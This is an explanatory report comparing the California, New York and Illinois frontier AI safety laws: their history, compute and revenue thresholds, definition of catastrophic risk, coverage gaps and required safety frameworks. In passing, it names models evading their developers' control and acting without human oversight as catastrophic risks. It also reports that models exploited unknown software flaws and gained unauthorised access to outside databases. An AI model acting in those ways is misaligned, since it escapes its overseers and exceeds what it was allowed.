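# State frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois: published risk frameworks, disclosed risk assessments, internal governance and independent audits

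## Where the three laws came from and what they have in common

Three US states have laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and its legislature rewrote the act in March 2026. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The acts share most of their definitions and long stretches of identical text. Each requires a small group of companies to write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and to give the public and the state certain information about their models. None of the acts requires a company to get state approval before training or releasing a model. As of early December 2026, only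 California's act is in force; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Frontier models and their developers

Chatbots and coding agents run on foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can be used for a wide range of tasks. All three acts define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They use the number of operations as a proxy for capability, on the theory that the models able to do new and dangerous things will mostly be the ones that took the most computing to train. The acts place the heaviest duties on developers of frontier models that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which they call large frontier developers.

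The findings at the start of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give the California legislature's reasons for singling these companies out. The legislature wrote that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, through both misuse and malfunction, and it named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

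Legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged in another finding that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The focus on the frontier therefore reflects a judgement about where serious risks are likely to appear first.

Another finding explains why a law seemed necessary. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated this finding nearly word for word.

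### The promises made at Seoul

Those voluntary frameworks owe much to an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced there that 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu, had agreed to a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, at what threshold a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More companies signed later.

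These commitments were not enforceable, so a company that published a vague framework, or none, broke a promise but faced no legal consequences. The state laws kept the central element of the Seoul commitments, a risk framework that the developer writes for itself, and attached legal consequences to it. While SB 53 was still a bill, the office of its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said in a California State Senate press release that it would codify the voluntary commitments of California's leading developers, so that all of them would compete on level terms.

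None of the three acts includes the last of the Seoul promises, which was to hold back a model whose risks the developer cannot control. A developer that writes such a rule into its own framework must still follow it, because all three acts require developers to comply with their frameworks.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a law, Wiener's SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act), went much further. It passed both houses of the legislature in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess each model and determine that it could not create an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm.

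Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares SB 53 with the earlier bill, describes that bill's more contentious duties. The earlier bill required a developer to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began. It also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, presumably because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model it has given away.

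Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored how they were used. In his veto message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Yet he wrote in the same message that developers must adopt safety protocols. The blogger thezvi,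 in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required anyone spending $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow a safety protocol.

The act that Newsom signed a year later bears thezvi out to a fair degree. It still selects models by the computing used to develop them, now with a revenue test as well, regardless of the setting in which people use them. It also keeps the duty to write, publish and follow a protocol. It drops most of the rest: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the very large penalties.

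### From the California Report to three statutes

When he issued the veto, Newsom also convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the California report treats transparency as the key to learning more about frontier AI safety and proposes that independent experts test models for performance, safety and vulnerabilities. The California report also recommended protection for whistleblowers.

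Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the group's approach, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's law took a more complicated path, which has led to many inaccurate descriptions of it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its version was in some ways stricter than California's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, that version covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing and prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

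In her signing memorandum, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

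The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the December text and replaced it with a new article. It removed the ban on deployment and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators did win a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Accounts of the RAISE Act that mention $30 million fines or a ban on dangerous models describe the repealed version.

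The Illinois legislature gave SB 315 final passage on 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The act adopts California's structure and New York's 72-hour deadline, and it restores the yearly independent audit that California had dropped with SB 1047. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other two laws contains an equivalent requirement.

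CSIS compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules and concluded that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown duty. The states went ahead even though the federal government actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and that opposition may have given them another reason to stay close to what companies already did.

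### Trust but verify

In a statement for the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed SB 53 as a move towards their report's "trust but verify" principles, which describe the thinking behind this design.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, gives the fullest account of the idea. It starts from two facts. Much of the technical expertise on frontier models sits inside the companies that build them, so officials who tried to prescribe safeguards would know less than the people they regulate. AI also changes quickly enough to put governments in what the study calls an evidence dilemma. They may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof.

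The laws respond in three steps. First, they let the developer choose its own safeguards, set its own risk thresholds and decide how to test against them. They then require the developer to disclose what it chose and what it found. Finally, they give other people some means of checking. Anyone can compare a company's published framework with its conduct, and state officials receive reports that the public does not see. Employees in California and Illinois can raise concerns under legal protection. A company that makes a materially false statement about its risks, or departs from its own framework, faces a civil penalty. The disclosures are also meant to build up evidence for later rules.

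A company is liable for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to commit to as little as possible. The acts limit this problem by listing ten topics that every framework must address, from cybersecurity to the company's internal use of its models, but they set no minimum standard of safety for any of them. California's legislature seems to have understood this, since it stated its intent to create more transparency and added that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

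The other weak point is the second half of the slogan. SB 53 assigns no agency to test models and does not require developers to hire anyone else to do it. Developers must only describe how they use third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so most of what the state learns about a model still comes from its developer. Ziosi and the other writers, who are sympathetic to the law, accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They are not disinterested, because one of them, Cuéllar, co-led the California Report, worked on the Carnegie study and has since joined Anthropic. Illinois's audit is the most direct attempt so far to fill the gap, but the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

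In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology moves faster than detailed rules can follow. Events since SB 53 passed support his point about speed, but they also make it harder to accept a slow accumulation of evidence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that within a year models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They see SB 53 as a first step and think more should follow.

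### The shared duties and their dates

Five duties recur in the rest of the subject, four of them in all three states.

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own set of protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk.
- A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large one must include summaries of its risk assessments.
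- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large ones must also send it regular confidential summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models inside the company.
- A large developer must have internal governance practices to make sure that staff carry out the framework, and must describe them in it.
- In Illinois alone, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

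The acts start at different times:

| Law | Signed | In force | Later start for some duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; rewrite signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit: 1 January 2028 |

The December date for New York comes from the New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). For Illinois, Latham & Watkins give the signing date as 7 July, but Dougherty's photograph in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) shows the governor signing the bill in Chicago on 6 July.

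Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer that releases a model in 2027 must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, although Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because a developer of that size already needs a framework for California. The delay to the audit has more effect. A large frontier developer does not have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later, so throughout 2027 the Illinois act will require no outside check beyond those it shares with the California and New York laws.

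## Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

All of these duties depend on four terms that the three states define almost identically: foundation model, frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. A company that has never started to train a model above the computing threshold has no duties under any of the acts, even if its models are dangerous.

### Models and developers

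The text of SB 53 that AGORA archived defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind general chatbots and coding agents clearly meet all three conditions. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins probably does not, even if it took enormous computing power to train and could help someone design a pathogen.

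A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications. The total includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Every operation counts equally, even though low-precision operations take fewer computing resources than high-precision ones.

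A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to pass the threshold. In California and New York, a company appears to remain a frontier developer permanently, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model. The Illinois definition instead uses "trains, or initiates the training of", so a company that has stopped training frontier models has some room to argue that it is no longer a frontier developer.

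The $500 million test for a large frontier developer applies to gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a parent with it. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer would therefore count the retailer's sales. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer. The acts do not define control, and they do not limit the total to revenue from AI or from the United States.

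The duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | California, Illinois |
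| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | New York, Illinois |
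| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois |

The basic transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply without telling the public anything about whether its model could help cause a catastrophe. The civil penalties apply only to large developers.

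### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
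- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight applies only to the middle item, and it narrows that item considerably. Suppose a criminal group directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. Because a human supervises the model throughout and the model follows its user's instructions, the attack seems to fall outside all three items. If the group had told the model to attack the grid and then left it alone, the same damage would count. This distinction makes some sense if the legislatures were mainly worried about autonomous AI, but the findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers without that condition.

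The acts do not define "single incident", and the words could exclude harm that builds up over many separate acts. A model that carries out 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold. A developer could therefore argue that its framework need not address them. A prosecutor could reply that 10,000 frauds by copies of one model, in one campaign and using one method, are a single incident. That reply is stronger for a computer worm that spreads from one release to thousands of hospitals than for unconnected users who each discover the same trick.

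Three exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, including military use, and risks from a model acting in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

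The textbook exclusion will cause the most argument. Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon is in published papers, but a beginner may not know which papers matter or why an experiment failed. A model that explains this gives help that is hard to find elsewhere in "substantially similar form", so its advice may not be exempt even if the underlying facts are public.

Investors' losses are also excluded, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value caused by a model's behaviour would not count as property damage. New York and Illinois each have a separate provision on this, and a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists the same exemption among the late changes to SB 53.

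### Estimating a model's training compute

Most developers keep their training compute secret, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, and the training program then works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter and the adjustment about four. This gives a rule of thumb:

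training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters enter the sum.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the figures for its Claude models, but people do guess. In a comment under a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the user Vladimir_Nesov guessed that some of the company's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and learned from about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The initial training would then have taken:

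6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

That is below the threshold, but the developer must also count any later training. The table shows two models with this initial run but different amounts of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Initial training | Later training | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
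| Model B | 7.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |

Model B might be slightly better than Model A at mathematics or programming, and a user might not notice the difference. Even so, only Model B's developer must publish a transparency report on its model.

Vladimir_Nesov's earlier guess for the same Opus models was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which comes to 3.0 × 10^26 operations, not counting any later training. The two guesses differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An informed outsider therefore cannot reliably tell whether the laws cover a given model, and neither could a state official without the developer's records.

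The acts also do not fully specify which computing counts toward the threshold. The acts include computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate a very large number of practice answers, and the natural reading is that generating those answers counts. It is less clear whether a developer must count training runs it abandoned, or the computing another model used to write some of the training text. A developer close to the threshold has some freedom to choose the interpretation it prefers.

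### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Many companies download a model whose developer has published its weights (its parameters) and fine-tune it for their own purposes instead of training one from scratch. A medical software company might fine-tune a frontier model this way using 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The resulting model is presumably a frontier model, because it took more than 10^26 operations in total. But the company is probably not a frontier developer in California or New York, because both acts apply the threshold to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use".

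Illinois dropped those words. Its act covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the specifications include the original training run. A lawyer could argue that the act therefore covers even someone who only lightly fine-tunes an existing model. A draft of the bill had a clause on derivative models that could have settled the question, but the enacted text omits it. A court would probably reject the argument, since it would classify many small firms that have never trained a large model as frontier developers.

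The California and New York wording also has a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so neither would have to publish a transparency report. For such cases, the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act set a rough rule that a company modifying someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

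The company that published the original weights keeps its duties. Under all three acts, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights triggers a transparency report. A large company must also manage the catastrophic risks that foreseeably follow from the release. That ought to include the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, although the acts do not mention this.

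Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer distils a model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability at far lower cost. On a plain reading, the computing used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it inside the company and release a distilled version that took 5 × 10^25. The developer would have to cover the large model in its framework and send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using it internally. The public would get no transparency report on the large model, because it was never released, or on the small one, because it is not a frontier model.

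### Start-ups, universities and foreign developers

A start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a model well above the threshold while having almost no sales. It is then a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework or risk assessments, even though its model may be as dangerous as any other. The revenue test is meant to spare companies that cannot afford a compliance department, but it wrongly exempts this one, which can pay for lawyers and safety researchers with investors' money.

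The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to researchers in New York. California and Illinois have no such exemption. A large private university in those states takes in far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a frontier model it would count as a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI, though training costs currently make this unlikely. Public universities may fall outside the Illinois law because its definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

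None of the acts exempts foreign companies. New York has the clearest territorial rule, which limits its act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The act covers a Chinese company that offers a frontier model to users in New York. It also seems to cover a company that publishes its model's weights from abroad, once somebody runs the model on a server in the state. Illinois uses similar words, but only for the disclosure statement that a large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. SB 53's definitions don't mention location, so California would have to rely on the general rules about when a state may regulate a company based elsewhere. Those rules should let it regulate companies that sell to Californians, but collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be harder.

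In all three states, giving a model to an outside party does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes, so a developer there can share an unreleased model with academics for general study without first publishing a transparency report.

### The Claude models below the threshold

When California passed SB 53, most commentators assumed that the leading models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and that others would follow. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, warned that more models could pass a fixed threshold as computing became cheaper, and that the act could end up covering companies legislators had meant to exclude.

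The opposite problem, frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations, has arisen first. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, which cited a clarification from the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI systems took over more of the research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

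The statement is good evidence because it runs against Anthropic's interest. The company gave up a trade secret and drew attention to the fact that many of its products are not covered by a law it had supported. But it did not publish a figure for each model, and its strongest models could be above the threshold, because the statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir_Nesov thinks the top models, sold as Mythos and Fable, are probably above it and several Opus models are probably below.

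If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, and it must still have a framework and carry out its other duties for the models above the threshold. For a Claude model below it, most of the law falls away:

- Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, or any summary of its risk assessments.
- The framework that the acts require has to apply only to frontier models, so it can leave this one out.
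- The regular summaries to the state about internal use do not have to mention it.
- Nothing the model does can be a critical safety incident, since every part of that definition refers to a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with other foundation models anyway. New York's act has no such sentence.
- The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers only statements about frontier models.
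- The Illinois auditor, who checks compliance with these same duties, has no reason to look at it.

McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation.

A company whose models were all below the computing threshold would have no duties under the three acts, whatever its revenue. This matters more for the future than Anthropic's own position. If algorithms keep improving, developers will need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. A well-run company could then match today's most dangerous models without ever becoming a frontier developer, and it would not have to notify the state of its existence.

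Anthropic can still voluntarily publish a system card for every model, extend its framework to all of them and report incidents to the state where the law does not require it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. These measures go well beyond what SB 53 requires, but Anthropic can stop them at any time and its competitors do not have to adopt them.

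The framework might be an exception, since a large developer is liable for violating its own framework. If Anthropic wrote that its framework applied to every Claude model and then ignored it for a small one, a state attorney general could try to enforce the promise. The company would answer that a frontier AI framework is by definition about catastrophic risk, which only a frontier model can pose. Either side could win, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to put its promises about smaller models in a separate document.

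### Arguments about where to draw the line

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it in advance. Before training begins, the developer knows roughly how much computing it has bought but cannot know what the finished model will be able to do. The test also costs little to apply, and nearly every company that uses AI is spared from asking whether the law covers it. A revenue threshold has similar advantages, since companies already keep accounts. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends SB 53 for its narrow scope but raises the concern that even the law's limited reporting duties could turn into box-ticking.

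The compute and revenue thresholds now look too high in one respect, because they miss developers that use compute efficiently and start-ups that have ample funding but little revenue. Most proposed alternatives would cover more of the risk but be less simple.

The smallest change would be to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

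The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than that poses systemic risk, and it gives the provider extra duties to assess risks and report incidents. It would cover both Model A and Model B. It has no revenue test, so it also covers start-ups with no sales. A provider can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The American acts don't let regulators designate models this way, so a model trained with 9.3 × 10^25 operations is outside them even if everyone, including its developer, agrees that it is dangerous.

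David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he described the proposed threshold as about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models, which he took to be roughly 10^27 operations. Anthropic's disclosure four days after his 30 November remarks makes that comparison look doubtful, at least for most of the Claude models. His concern about small companies is reasonable, but the $500 million revenue test mostly addresses it. Under that test, a small developer above 10^25 would have to provide a list of languages and intended uses, report incidents and be honest about its risks, but would not need a framework or an auditor.

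The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative published by the California Attorney General, lists six measures of a company's scale. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and more than 500 employees working on AI. These tests would cover a start-up with no sales, but they would be harder to apply because a private company's valuation can change quickly and there is no agreed definition of an AI employee.

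The same initiative adds a test of what the company's systems can do. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, described a measure of this design under which a new state commission would set the capability threshold. This is the most direct approach, because the laws are ultimately about what AI systems can do, but it is also the hardest to administer. Nobody can apply the test before training, the state would need experts who could run it, and a developer that wanted to avoid being covered would have a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities.

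Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, as a way for laboratories to pace their own progress. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a legal test based on it would miss whatever a model learned at that stage.

In recommendations published in November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration suggested that the state go much further and set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That would largely end the policy of regulating only frontier AI and reopen the question of burdens on small firms, which the thresholds were meant to avoid.

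Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and keeping the existing revenue test seems the best immediate fix. Developers would still have advance notice, and small companies would still have only light duties. But the new threshold will become outdated, as 10^26 has, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. It would therefore be worth adding a power, like the European Commission's, to designate particular models.

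### California's yearly review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the act, "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced companies among them.

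The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and match a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. It must hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the conflicting guesses about Opus show. Requiring developers to tell the state their training compute, in confidence if necessary, would fix much of this problem without changing the threshold.

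The deadline for public comments on the first review passed before Anthropic disclosed its training figures. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department would consider only comments received through its online form before 1 June 2026. Anthropic began to recommend 10^25 that same month and disclosed the figures six months later. The department can still take the disclosure into account, because the act tells it to assess recent evidence. The state's register, in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows no filing yet.

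The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature must pass a new law to change the compute threshold. The Reason Foundation leaves open whether the department will be able to persuade it to do so. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, and would have covered some foundation models below the threshold. Amendments removed both provisions, according to the Assembly's committee analysis. Either one would have let California respond quickly to the problem Anthropic has described. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

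The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has not been told to reconsider the single-incident rule or the gap for human-directed cyberattacks. New York's new office and the Illinois emergency management agency may recommend changes to any part of their acts, but their first reports are not due until January 2028 and January 2029, respectively. If California lowers its threshold in 2027 and the other states wait for their reports, a model such as Model A would count as a frontier model in California but be unregulated in New York and Illinois.

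## The published safety framework

Most of the other duties on large developers, from the transparency reports to the Illinois audit, refer to the frontier AI framework.

All three acts require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Suppose a company decides to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. It must write this down as a protocol, implement the protocol by hiring biologists and building the tests, and comply with it by running the tests on every new model, even one it is in a hurry to release. It must also publish the protocol on its website, so the public can see what it has committed to do.

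The penalty clauses in the New York and Illinois acts cover a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a compliant one, but they do not mention failure to implement it. This omission probably matters little, because a developer that never builds the tests its framework describes will soon break the framework by not running them. All three acts also prohibit false statements about implementation.

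A developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### The ten required matters

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists the same topics as the other two acts. Some examples below come from documents companies wrote for SB 53, and others come from their older voluntary policies.

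A framework must describe how the developer sets and tests for capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes able to contribute to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study of how developers revise their frameworks, points out that the September 2025 version compares progress only with "historical rates". An outsider could in principle check whether the rate of progress had doubled, but without a number it is much less clear what would count as substantial acceleration.

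The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying, analysing and accepting "systemic risk", the term used in European law. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how its practices align with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that combines the two sets of requirements and marks the source of each clause.

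Mitigations are the safeguards a developer applies when a model reaches a threshold. Meta's April 2026 framework allows the company to release a model that tests as high-risk if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower and Meta has strong evidence that they will withstand deliberate attacks. The previous version's rule for such a model was "Do not release".

Two of the topics concern the decision to release a model. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally", a phrase the acts do not define. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory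 Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which can also decide without the group. OpenAI works with outside parties to test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available".

The security topic covers only unreleased model weights, since published weights are no longer secret. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, describes regular tests and independent reviews of the company's security controls. These include penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and rehearsals of how staff would respond to an attack.

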